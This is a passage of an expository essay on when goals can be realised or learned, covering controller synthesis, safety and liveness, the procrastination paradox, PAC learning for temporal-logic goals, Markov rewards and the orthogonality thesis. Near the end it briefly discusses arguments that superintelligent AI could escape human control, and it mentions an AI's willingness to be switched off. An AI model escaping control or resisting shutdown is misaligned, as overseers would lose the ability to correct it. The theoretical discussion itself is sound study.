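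This form has a loophole if the pump works well. Suppose the forecast is "high", the controller runs the pump, and the pump brings the water down by one o'clock. The water is not high, so the controller has broken the original order. But the forecast was also wrong, so E is false, which makes "E implies M" true, and the controller has met its specification by making the forecast wrong. The owner can close the loophole by making both the forecast and the order about something the pump does not affect, such as whether enough water will run into the mine during the next hour to make the level high if the pump stays off.

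The assumption also needs support. A sensor can report the present water level accurately because the water is there to measure. But if nothing at noon determines how much water will run in, a forecaster who must give the right forecast at noon about one o'clock needs the same clairvoyance that the controller needed before the repair.

But sometimes an agent can tell from present facts what will happen. If all the mine's water comes from a stream and takes an hour to seep down through the rock, a gauge in the stream at noon shows how much water will reach the mine at one. The forecast then depends on how water moves through the rock, which the designer can check.

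Another of Letier and van Lamsweerde's examples has a similar solution. The gate at a railway crossing should be open whenever no train will be in the crossing for a certain time ahead. The gate's controller cannot monitor trains that have not arrived yet, but a detector far enough up the line can pick up every train that could arrive within that time, as long as no train goes faster than the designer assumed.

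An agent may be unable to guarantee even a goal about the present. Suppose a controller must keep a train's doors closed whenever the train is moving. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's model, the controller can respond to what it monitors only at the next moment, so if it learns that the train is moving while the doors are open, the goal has already been violated. They count this as a special case of reference to the future. A designer can avoid the problem by not letting the train start until the doors have closed.

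### The pump that is always on

The owner might instead order the switch to be on whenever the water is high. The controller can't monitor the water, but it could leave the switch on all the time. This strategy does not meet Letier and van Lamsweerde's requirement of an exact match, because the goal also allows histories in which the mine is dry and the pump is off.

Abadi, Lamport and Wolper (1989), in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, would accept it. They require only that the goal allow every history a strategy can produce. The strategy may leave out any number of other histories that the goal allows. Under this weaker requirement, an agent can sometimes realise a goal about something it cannot monitor, by acting in a way that is right whatever the facts are.

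The order about noon also becomes realisable under the weaker requirement, though not in a way the owner would like. The controller can leave the pump off forever, so that it never runs the pump when the water will be low. The owner could try to prevent this by replacing "only if" with "if and only if". Always leaving the pump off then violates the order on Monday, while always running it violates the order on Tuesday. Since the controller cannot tell the two days apart at noon, the new order is unrealisable under both definitions.

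The two definitions suit different purposes. Letier and van Lamsweerde want to divide work between agents, and an exact match shows that an agent has the information its job calls for. They require that some transition system could do everything the goal allows, not that the finished controller does. A controller with several goals will usually have to be stricter than any one of them requires. The weaker requirement is enough for finding out whether a goal can be achieved. For example, a pump that never stops keeps a mine dry, even though it doesn't do everything the goal allows.

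### A game against the weather

In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church asked whether there is a general method for deciding if a circuit can meet a given specification, whatever inputs it receives, and for building the circuit if it can. This *synthesis* problem is difficult because a circuit must choose each output before it receives later inputs.

Some early methods overlooked this. Pnueli reports that Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson both concluded around 1981 that a specification is realisable if it is satisfiable, which means that at least one possible history meets it. The order to run the pump if and only if the water will be high in an hour is satisfiable, since the pump might happen to run at the right times. Pnueli notes that such solutions are acceptable only when the environment fully cooperates. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) instead treats the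 environment as an adversary.

Synthesis then becomes an infinite game. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs, and the system wins if the resulting history is one that the goal allows. Abadi and colleagues show that a specification is realisable exactly when the system has a *winning strategy*, which is a rule that wins whatever the environment does. The game treats the environment as an opponent, but a winning strategy also works when the environment has no aims, as with weather that could flood a mine, because it wins against every possible sequence of inputs.

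When the goal is to avoid certain states, one can find the winning strategy by elimination. Suppose the water in the mine can stand at 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, and anything above 3 is a flood. Each hour, between 0 and 2 units run in. If this does not cause a flood, the controller can then pump some water out. One starts with all four safe levels and crosses out every level from which some inflow would cause a flood or leave the controller unable to get back to a level still on the list. One repeats this until nothing changes.

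| Levels still on the list | Pump removes up to 2 units | Pump removes up to 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| After round 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| After round 2 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 0, 1 | none |

The first round removes levels 2 and 3 from the list with either pump, because an inflow of 2 units would cause a flood at once. With the stronger pump, the controller can always return the water to level 1 if it starts there. With the weaker pump, an inflow of 2 units at level 1 leaves the water at level 2 after pumping, and level 2 is no longer on the list. The second round therefore removes level 1, and the third removes level 0 for a similar reason. With the weaker pump, the controller cannot guarantee a dry mine from any starting level, even if the mine would stay dry in most years.

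An assumption about the weather can change which goals the controller can guarantee. Suppose an hour with 2 units of inflow is always followed by an hour with none. The weaker pump is then enough if the water starts at 0 or 1, because the controller has a dry hour to recover. Pnueli gives a similar example, in which an arbiter shares one resource between two clients. The arbiter cannot guarantee that it will serve both unless it can assume that a client will eventually release the resource, since otherwise the first client could keep it forever.

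For a very broad class of specifications, the *Borel* ones, learning exactly how the environment will behave does not let a designer guarantee more goals. Abadi and colleagues call a specification *weakly realisable* if, for every environment that follows a fixed rule, a designer who knew the rule could meet the specification. They prove that for Borel specifications this is equivalent to ordinary realisability. The exceptions they know of all seem artificial.

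This result holds because an environment's rule can depend on what the system does. Suppose that in one mine the water is high at one o'clock exactly when the pump is off at noon, as could happen with a good pump in a wet mine. The owner's "if and only if" order then fails whether or not the pump runs, even if the designer knows the rule. Knowing the rule would be enough if the water level followed a timetable that the pump could not affect, but the definition requires the designer to succeed under every possible rule.

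### Two identical tins

The controller in the water game can see the water level, but many agents have to act without seeing everything that matters. Suppose the kitchen robot has two identical tins, one containing tea and the other gravy powder, and the first thing it spoons into the pot must be tea. Choosing the left tin succeeds if the tea is there, and choosing the right tin succeeds otherwise. Since neither choice succeeds in both cases, the robot cannot guarantee tea without finding out more.

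Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes John Reif's method for turning a game like this into one with full information. Each position in the new game is a set of old positions that the player cannot tell apart. The robot starts in the set {tea on the left, tea on the right}. If it opens the left tin and looks, it moves to a set with one member, from which it has a winning choice. If the order forbids it to open a tin before choosing one, it stays in the larger set and has no winning strategy. Looking can therefore be part of a strategy even when the goal does not mention it.

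Deciding whether a goal can be guaranteed is much harder when two agents have different information. Pnueli and Rosner found that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether two independent agents have strategies that together meet it when each receives inputs that the other doesn't see. An algorithm does exist for some arrangements of agents, such as a pipeline, in which each agent receives its information from the one before. But the time it needs can grow extremely fast with the number of agents.

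### The cost of finding a strategy

Even for one agent, finding out whether a goal is realisable can take an enormous amount of computation. Pnueli's *linear temporal logic* is a language for specifications with operators such as "next", "always" and "until". To solve the game, a program first translates the specification into an automaton, a machine that reads a history step by step and tracks which requirements are still open. For a specification of length *n*, the number of states in this automaton can be exponential in *n*. The program must then convert it into a *deterministic* automaton, one with a single possible next state at each step, which can cause a second exponential increase in the number of states.

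Ignoring constants, the worst case grows like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length. This gives 65,536 for a length of 4, about 4.3 billion for 5, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 6. Each extra symbol squares the number. A better algorithm cannot remove this growth in general, because the problem is complete for doubly exponential time. Pnueli says the result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

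Checking whether a specification contradicts itself usually takes much less computation than checking whether an agent can realise it. For systems with finitely many states, Abadi and colleagues can check for a contradiction in polynomial time, but their method for checking realisability takes exponential time. So a designer may learn quickly that a specification is consistent and still not know whether any agent could carry it out.

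Their definition also counts strategies that no program can compute, so a goal that is realisable in their sense might still be impossible for a computer to guarantee. They accept this because they want to know whether a specification makes demands on parts of the world that the designer doesn't control, and they describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient for a real implementation.

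The worst case is uncommon. Researchers have since restricted the specification language or searched only for small implementations. According to Finkbeiner, programs using these methods have produced an arbiter for a widely used on-chip communication standard and a driver for an Intel ethernet controller.

### Guarantees and good bets

Most goals outside engineering, and many within it, have no winning strategy. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) observe that the first version of a goal is often too ideal. For example, a scientific journal has good reason to want every review back within four weeks, even though this will sometimes fail because a reviewer has the wrong deadline in mind, the request gets lost, or the author's file won't open. They call such conditions *obstacles* and propose looking for them systematically before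 anyone builds the system. The designer can then weaken the goal, add goals that make an obstacle rarer or less harmful, or give the task to a different agent.

An agent that cannot guarantee a goal can pursue it by choosing the action with the best expected result. Suppose running the pump for an hour costs 1 unit and always prevents a flood, while cleaning up after a flood costs 30 units. With the pump off, the chance of a flood in that hour is 90 per cent if the forecast is "high" and 2 per cent if it is "low". After a "high" forecast, leaving the pump off has an expected cost of 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, so the controller should run it. After a "low" forecast, the expected cost is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 units, which is less than the 1 unit it costs to run the pump, so the controller should leave it off.

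If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through a hundred hours with "low" forecasts without a flood is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. So the controller can make the right choice every hour and the mine will still probably flood. The owner hasn't made a mistake by using the controller, because pumping for all hundred hours would cost 100 units, while the floods cost 60 on average. But the controller is a poor choice if the owner's goal was that the mine *never* flood.

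If the loss from a flood exceeds 50 units, the controller should run the pump after a "low" forecast too, so the pump is always on, as before. When failure is bad enough, the strategy with the best expected result can also be the one that guarantees success, and the forecast no longer affects what the agent should do.

An agent that has no winning strategy would be making a mistake if it treated the weather as an adversary. The person with the weaker pump loses the game from every level, and all losses in the game are equally bad. The theory therefore provides no reason to prefer switching the pump on to leaving it off, although anyone looking after a mine would switch it on.

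### Whether an unrealisable goal is still a goal

The robot with the broken kettle has the goal of making tea, although it will fail. One could object that an agent only *wishes* for what it cannot bring about, and this is partly true. A person who knows that the last bus has gone may wish to catch it, but she isn't likely to run to the stop. However, her belief that the bus has gone keeps her at home, and it would do so even if she were wrong about the timetable and the bus were still there.

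Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analyse intention as choosing a goal and being committed to it, and specify when an agent can drop the goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise the strictest kind of commitment in this theory. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable.

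Both conditions depend on what the agent believes. The robot that doesn't know its kettle has failed therefore still has the goal of tea at four. A robot that wrongly believes its kettle has failed may drop a goal it could have achieved. The robot with the impossible seating order can go on carrying cups until it works out that the count will never be right. To explain why it carries them, we have to count its unrealisable goal as a goal.

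Believing that a goal is unachievable is also different from believing that one can't guarantee it. A robot that gave up every goal it couldn't guarantee would never make tea in a house where kettles sometimes break, even on the many afternoons when the kettle worked.

Someone deciding which goals to *set* has more reason to ask whether they are realisable. In 2005, Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson proposed four criteria for rational goals, which Edvardsson Björnberg restates in *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (2009). A goal should be precise, attainable and motivating, and it should be possible to evaluate progress towards it. The criteria rest on the view that people usually set a goal because they want to reach a certain state and believe that setting the goal will make this more likely.

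She uses "attainable" to mean that it should be possible to achieve the goal, *or at least to approach it*. This includes many goals that no strategy can guarantee, and some that nobody can achieve. A transport department cannot guarantee that nobody ever dies on its roads, but it can reduce the number of deaths. Even the impossible seating order can be approached. If eight guests sit at the round table, the robot can give seven of them exactly one more cup than the guest on their left. But no outcome comes close to having both tea and no tea in the house at four.

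Judging whether an agent has approached a goal requires something like a utility function that measures what the person who set the goal cares about. If the goal is to have eight guests at a tea party, seven may be good enough. But someone who jumps seven eighths of the way across a ravine ends up worse off than if he had not jumped, even though he got closer to the other side.

Attainability can also conflict with the other criteria. Edvardsson Björnberg notes that the features that help a goal guide action may make it less motivating. She also calls it rather meaningless to set a goal that people would have achieved anyway. One answer is to combine a distant goal that motivates people with nearer ones that guide their actions. Letier and van Lamsweerde do roughly the same when they break an unrealisable goal into parts that single agents can realise.

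The smaller goals have to serve the larger one, though. Edvardsson Björnberg imagines a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes. It makes this goal more specific, first as solving a higher percentage of sex crimes, and then as removing from its list any sex crime not solved within three weeks. The department can guarantee the last goal because it controls the list, but it can achieve that goal without solving any crimes.

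## Goals that depend on an unending future

If the robot has to make tea by four o'clock, we can check at four whether it has. If it only has to make tea *at some time*, with no deadline, then on any day without tea, the tea may still come. This is an *open-ended goal*, the kind that Letier and van Lamsweerde's theorem rules out as an unbounded achievement. To see what is wrong with such goals, we need to consider histories that never end.

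### What a finite record can settle

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats each run of a computer program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, the sequence repeats its last state forever. A *property* is a set of such sequences, so, like a goal, it divides histories into those that satisfy it and those that don't.

A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, for example that a mine never floods. If a history violates the property, it does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A *liveness* property requires that something good happens eventually. However a history begins, it could still continue in a way that satisfies the property.

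A finite record can therefore refute a safety goal but not an open-ended one. For confirmation, it is the other way round.

| Goal | Can a finite record show failure? | Can a finite record show success? |
|---|---|---|
| The mine never floods | Yes | No |
| There is tea at some time | No | Yes |
| There is tea again and again, forever | No | No |
| There is tea by four | Yes | Yes |

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, Bostrom's machine that calculates the digits of pi forever must never write a wrong digit, which is a safety property, and must always go on to write another, which is a liveness property. An idle machine has the first property, and a machine that writes random digits forever has the second.

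The general proof works the same way. For any goal, the safety part allows every history that never reaches a point from which success is impossible. Some of these histories still fail, because success always remains possible but never comes. The liveness part excludes exactly those histories. So the only ways to fail at any goal are to do something irreparable or to put off success forever.

An open-ended goal is still meaningful, since histories with tea differ from histories without tea as clearly as before. But if the robot fails, no observer can ever know it.

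### A button with no best day

An open-ended goal may be easy to meet and still have no best way of meeting it. Suppose a robot can press a button once, on any day from day 1 onwards. Pressing on day *t* earns 1 − 1/(*t* + 1) points, and never pressing earns 0. The robot would earn 0.5 points on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. Whichever day it chooses, pressing a day later would earn slightly more, so no plan is best.

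Choosing the day at random does not help. Every payoff is below 1, so the average payoff of a random plan is also below 1, and some fixed day has a higher payoff than that average. A robot that checks each morning whether tomorrow would be better will always find that it would, so it will never press the button. This is the worst outcome, even though each comparison was correct. Demski's button was easier because its payoff was the same whenever the agent pressed it.

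The robot can still do well if it doesn't require the best possible plan. If it presses on day 99, its payoff is within 0.01 of a limit that no plan can reach. The payoffs don't determine how small a gap is acceptable, so the robot or its designer must decide that separately.

### Trusting tomorrow's agent

An agent can fail by waiting even when waiting brings no extra payoff. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a button to go down and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in the same situation the next day, with the same program.

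The agent reasons that if it leaves the button alone today, tomorrow's version of itself will either press it or have an argument that the button will go down anyway. It concludes that it doesn't need to press the button today. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. Unlike the robot in the previous example, this agent has a best plan, which is to press the button at once. It fails because it wrongly concludes that waiting is just as good.

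The formal version uses an agent whose default action is to press the button. The agent does something else only when it can check a proof that doing so is at least as good. To wait, it must trust that whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.

If both agents use the same formal theory, that theory would have to prove that whatever it proves is true. By *Löb's theorem*, a theory that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" about some statement also proves the statement itself. A theory that proves this about every statement therefore proves everything, including falsehoods. An agent that uses standard set theory avoids this, because standard set theory does not prove that whatever it proves is true. But that agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. It also can't justify harmless changes to its own program if the new version will act on its own proofs. Fallenstein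 and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

One partial solution is a ladder of theories in which each theory proves that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can approve seven changes to itself. It might put off pressing the button seven times, but it would have to press it on the bottom rung.

An endless series of theories, each implying that the next can be trusted, has a different problem. In a write-up of a research workshop, Yudkowsky (2013) presents a theorem about such series by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. If the theories include ordinary arithmetic, they can be true only in *nonstandard models*, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every agent in the series could then have a proof that the button is pressed on some day,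 even though it is not pressed on any day numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

A commenter on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traced the error to a missing base case. Each agent passes the job to the next, and none has to do it. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, an agent will press the button. The commenter therefore doubted that the paradox needed solving.

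Real agents also break down, and an agent that saw even a small risk of this would have a reason to press today. Still, Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same paradox arises in a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs. The fairly narrow lesson for a designer is that an agent may rely on its successors, but not solely because they will rely on theirs.

### Learning from a limited number of trials

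So far, the agents have known how their buttons work. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent starts without knowing the rules of its environment and learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. A designer would like to know in advance how many trials the agent will need.

The standard guarantee is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The designer chooses an accuracy ε and a risk δ. The agent must then learn, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, because nobody knows those beforehand.

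Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that among goals stated in Pnueli's linear temporal logic, exactly the *finitary* ones allow such a guarantee. A goal is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps after which every history has either succeeded or failed. "Tea within an hour" is finitary, but "tea at some time" and "never a flood" are not. A flood would violate "never a flood" at once, but however many steps pass without one, a flood could still come later.

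The proof uses pairs of environments that an agent can hardly tell apart. Suppose a vault has two levers that look the same. Each pull of the good lever has a probability of 0.0001 of opening the vault permanently, and each pull of the bad lever has the same probability of jamming it permanently. Otherwise, nothing happens. The agent wants the vault to open at some time. If it keeps pulling the good lever, it will succeed with probability 1, but if it keeps pulling the bad one, it will certainly fail.

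During training, the agent can start again with a fresh vault at any time. If *p* is the probability that a pull has an effect, the chance that *N* pulls all do nothing is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 0.0001 and the agent makes 1,000 pulls, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If every pull does nothing, the agent hasn't learned which lever is which and must guess, so its overall chance of choosing the good lever is about 55 per cent.

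More trials would help with this vault. Yang and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of log(2δ)/log(1 − *p*) trials, which is about 16,000 if the designer accepts a 10 per cent risk. But if each pull had a one-in-a-million chance of having an effect, the minimum would be about 1.6 million. Since the agent doesn't know *p*, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough for every vault.

A deadline changes this. If the vault must open within 100 pulls, even the good lever succeeds only about 1 per cent of the time. Choosing the bad lever lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point, so either lever is acceptable if the designer asked for a result within five points of the best. An event too rare to appear in a long enough set of trials is also too rare to matter much before the deadline. Without a deadline, the rare event will almost certainly happen eventually, so a mistake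 about it can turn almost certain success into certain failure.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on an environment like the vault, reducing *p* in steps from 0.1 to 0.001. As *p* fell, the algorithms needed far more samples to have a 90 per cent chance of learning a nearly optimal policy.

The theorem applies to guarantees that must hold in every environment, so a designer who knows something about the environment can do better. For example, if the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.0001, about 46,000 pulls give a 99 per cent chance of seeing the vault open or jam. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses a related quantity, the expected conditional distance, which is roughly the average number of steps to the target in the runs that reach it. For the good lever, this distance is 10,000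 pulls.

Some goals require something to happen again and again forever. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) reports the first near-optimal bounds on the number of samples needed for such goals when they have a constraint attached. It leaves goals with several constraints, and a wider class of infinite goals called *omega-regular*, to future work. These bounds don't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, which excludes only bounds that don't depend on the environment's probabilities.

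A later paper by the same researchers, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), studies goals that give each infinite history a number. Such a goal is *uniformly continuous* if its value depends very little on the distant future. More exactly, for every ε there must be a number *H* such that any two histories that agree for their first *H* steps have values within ε of each other. The designer can then cut every history off after *H* steps, fill in the rest in some fixed way, and have the agent learn the shorter goal with an error of at most ε.

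They also prove that if a program can calculate the value of every history to any desired accuracy, the goal is uniformly continuous and a program can find *H*. A computable goal is therefore learnable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although the researchers know of no goal in earlier work that is learnable without meeting it. The button that pays 1 − 1/(*t* + 1) doesn't meet it, because however long the robot has waited, the value of its history can still be 0 or nearly 1.

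### What a deadline or a discount changes

A deadline gives the robot with that button a best plan. If it must press by day 100, it should press on day 100, for a payoff of about 0.99. But the new goal makes a press on day 101 worthless, even though its payoff under the old goal was slightly higher. Deadlines can also have worse effects. For example, a controller that must keep a mine dry until the end of the century has no reason to keep the pump working after that.

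*Discounting* gradually reduces the value of later events. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, a payoff on day *t* counts for 0.99ᵗ of its original value. The robot should then press on day 9 or day 10, which are equally good and worth about 0.82. To estimate the value of any plan to within 0.01, it needs to look only 459 days ahead, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. A discounted goal of this kind is uniformly continuous and therefore learnable.

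Discounting also partly solves the procrastination paradox, because if pressing the button later is worth less, the agent can't conclude that waiting is just as good. Fallenstein and Soares offer a more general repair. They cite a result that allows an endless series of true theories in which each proves the next reliable, but only for statements that can be checked up to any given time. One such statement is the safety property that, for every time *t*, an AI has not destroyed the world by *t*. "The button goes down at some time" does not have this form, but a comparison between two discounted totals does.

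The drawback of discounting is clearest in the vault example, where it makes the goal learnable largely by making the agent almost stop caring about the vault. Suppose an open vault is worth 1, and the agent discounts by 1 per cent per pull. Always pulling the good lever is then worth less than 0.01, even though it is certain to open the vault eventually. The agent would therefore give up the vault forever in exchange for a biscuit worth 0.01.

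A discount factor closer to 1 brings the agent closer to the original goal. At 0.99999, the good lever is worth about 0.91, but the agent must look about 460,000 steps ahead instead of 459. Yang and colleagues describe several learning methods that make the same compromise. Each replaces a temporal-logic goal with an approximation that has adjustable settings, such as discount factors. The approximation is learnable at any fixed settings, but it matches the original goal only at a limit that the settings never reach.

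Whether the change matters depends on what somebody wanted. Tea is worth less if it comes next week, so a discount may describe the owner's goal better than "tea at some time" does. But a discount of 1 per cent a day implies that a flood in two years matters less than a thousandth as much as a flood today, and few people who live above a mine would agree with that.

### What a step-by-step reward can express

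Discounted rewards are convenient to learn from, but which goals can a designer turn into rewards? The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. A *Markov* reward, the usual kind, depends only on the agent's current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on what happened earlier.

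*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task that no Markov reward captures. An agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. No reward that depends only on the agent's current square and move makes these four policies better than all the others.

A smaller example, based on another of theirs, shows why. A robot serves one drink at a first table and then one at a second. The owner wants tea at one table and coffee at the other, and doesn't mind which goes where. Let the rewards be *a* for tea and *b* for coffee at the first table, and *c* for tea and *d* for coffee at the second. The two acceptable plans score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, while the two unacceptable ones score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. But

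(*a* + *d*) + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)

so the acceptable plans cannot both score higher than both of the others. The robot could solve the problem by remembering what it served first. The reward at the second table could then depend on whether the drinks differ.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a Markov reward that suits a given task in a finite environment, or for determining that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every condition they tested, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

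Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*, each of which gives probabilities to various finite histories. They prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
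- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step and lies between 0 and 1.

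The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and they already guarantee a reward of some kind. Each step can earn the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require a memory of everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, by making the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* equal to

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

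The two tables violate the fifth axiom. After tea at the first table, coffee is better than tea at the second, but after coffee at the first, coffee is worse than tea at the second. Multiplying the same difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it, but cannot reverse it.

Because the discount factor γ can vary from step to step, a Markov reward can express some open-ended goals. Suppose the goal is for a button to be pressed at some time. Each step of waiting gives a reward of 0 with γ = 1, and pressing gives a reward of 1 with γ = 0. A press on day 1,000 has the same value as a press today. Because the reward expresses the goal correctly, it gives the agent no reason to press sooner.

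Other infinite goals don't fit any ranking of finite histories. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time on, the finite histories it produces always rank at least as high. Suppose the goal is to make tea infinitely many times, however long the gaps, and one robot makes tea daily. A second robot makes no tea until its record so far ranks below the daily robot's. This must happen eventually, because never making tea again would fail the goal. The second robot then makes one pot, stops until its record ranks lower again, and repeats this forever. It makes tea infinitely many times, so it should count as equally good. But whatever the ranking, its record keeps falling below the daily robot's, so it doesn't meet the definition of at least as good.

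A designer may not need the whole ranking, however, if the policies with the highest reward also achieve the goal. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) takes this approach, using the average reward per step over an endless run. It covers *absolute liveness* goals, such as "tea again and again forever". Alpern and Schneider define these as goals that a successful history still meets when any finite beginning is added before it. Since no early mistake can ruin such a goal, the agent can learn during a single endless run without restarting. But a finite delay doesn't change the average over an endless run, so an agent could do nothing for a thousand years without lowering its score.

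Some goals conflict with the standard axioms too. Suppose a robot should serve as much tea as possible while breaking no more than one cup on average. One plan serves 10 cups and breaks one, and another serves 20 and breaks two, so the robot must prefer the first. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays in its cupboard, the second plan serves 10 cups and breaks one on average, while the first serves only 5, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate independence. Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must hold that any two goals can be compared.

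Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. This excludes another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The assumption seems harmless for tea, but less so for the goal that an AI *would* let people switch it off, which a commenter raised against Byrnes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies risk-sensitive tasks, tasks with several objectives, and *modal* tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. It looks for exact conditions under which a Markov reward is enough, whereas Abel and colleagues gave only counterexamples for their types of task.

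More recent work has mostly questioned the scope of the five-axiom theorem rather than its correctness. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a way the hypothesis was not designed to capture. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that researchers have valued Markov rewards less for what they can express than for how easily algorithms can work with them. It also describes a 2025 extension that handles goals such as keeping a total within a given range. For example, a robot that must serve between 10 and 12 cups in a day has to keep a count, because it cannot tell from the cup in its hand whether to serve another. The robot with two tables similarly has to remember which drink it served first.

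## Whether every goal is compatible with high intelligence

Only a reward with a memory can express the goal about the two tables, so a goal that one design cannot hold may be possible for another. Supporters of the orthogonality thesis think that for nearly every goal, some highly intelligent design can hold it. Their opponents often attack a stronger claim, so it helps to separate three claims.

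The *possibility claim* is that for every goal, some highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. The *no-extra-difficulty claim* is that such an agent would face no difficulty beyond achieving the goal itself, so it would not have to be unusually complicated, slow or confused about itself. The *equal-likelihood claim* is that the processes that produce intelligent agents, such as evolution, engineering and training, are as likely to give them one goal as another.

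A pack of 52 cards can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, and no order makes the pack heavier or harder to hold. But nearly every pack leaves the factory in the same order. So the equivalents of the possibility and no-extra-difficulty claims are true for packs of cards, but the equivalent of the equal-likelihood claim is false.

Yudkowsky calls the possibility claim the weak form of the orthogonality thesis and the no-extra-difficulty claim the strong form. Neither form is about what anyone will build. The name may cause some of the confusion, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests the equal-likelihood claim.

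The thesis matters because of an argument that AI endangers human survival. The philosopher Müller and a co-author describe the standard version of this argument as having two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. The possibility claim is enough to answer someone who thinks that a very intelligent machine would *have* to be kind. Showing that it would *probably* be unkind requires evidence about how people make such machines. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, therefore adds a separate claim that, with current methods, superintelligent AIs could end up with an enormous variety of final goals that researchers can't easily predict or shape. Even this doesn't mean that all those goals are equally likely.

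### The goals that Armstrong leaves out

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong makes the most detailed case for the possibility claim in *General purpose intelligence* (2012). He wrote for philosophers who assume that a clever enough machine would work out the right morality, and he wanted them to give reasons for that assumption. By intelligence he means the ability to achieve goals effectively in many kinds of situation. He informally defines an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, which is the plasticity that Braithwaite and Nagel wrote about.

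Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be an idiot might start out clever, but it wouldn't stay clever for long, and it is hard to see how it became clever in the first place. Another agent might want to prove the *Gödel statement* of the more intelligent being it could become. Any consistent formal reasoner of the kind that Gödel's theorem covers has such a statement, which is true but which it cannot prove. If the agent becomes that being, it will be unable to prove the statement.

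He also excludes goals that are too complex to state or check. An agent can't function if it needs five planets' worth of material to write its goal down, or five years every time it checks whether a plan serves the goal. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, similarly states the thesis for "any compact goal".

The complexity exclusion concedes little, because an address book the size of five planets would also cripple an agent, whatever its goal. The other exclusion is more interesting, because a highly intelligent agent can have a goal that it could not keep while staying highly intelligent. For example, an agent that wanted to become an idiot might need a difficult operation that nobody had invented, and it would need all its intelligence until the operation was over. Armstrong avoids such questions by claiming only that intelligent agents with a given goal can exist, not that intelligence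 and goals can vary freely over time.

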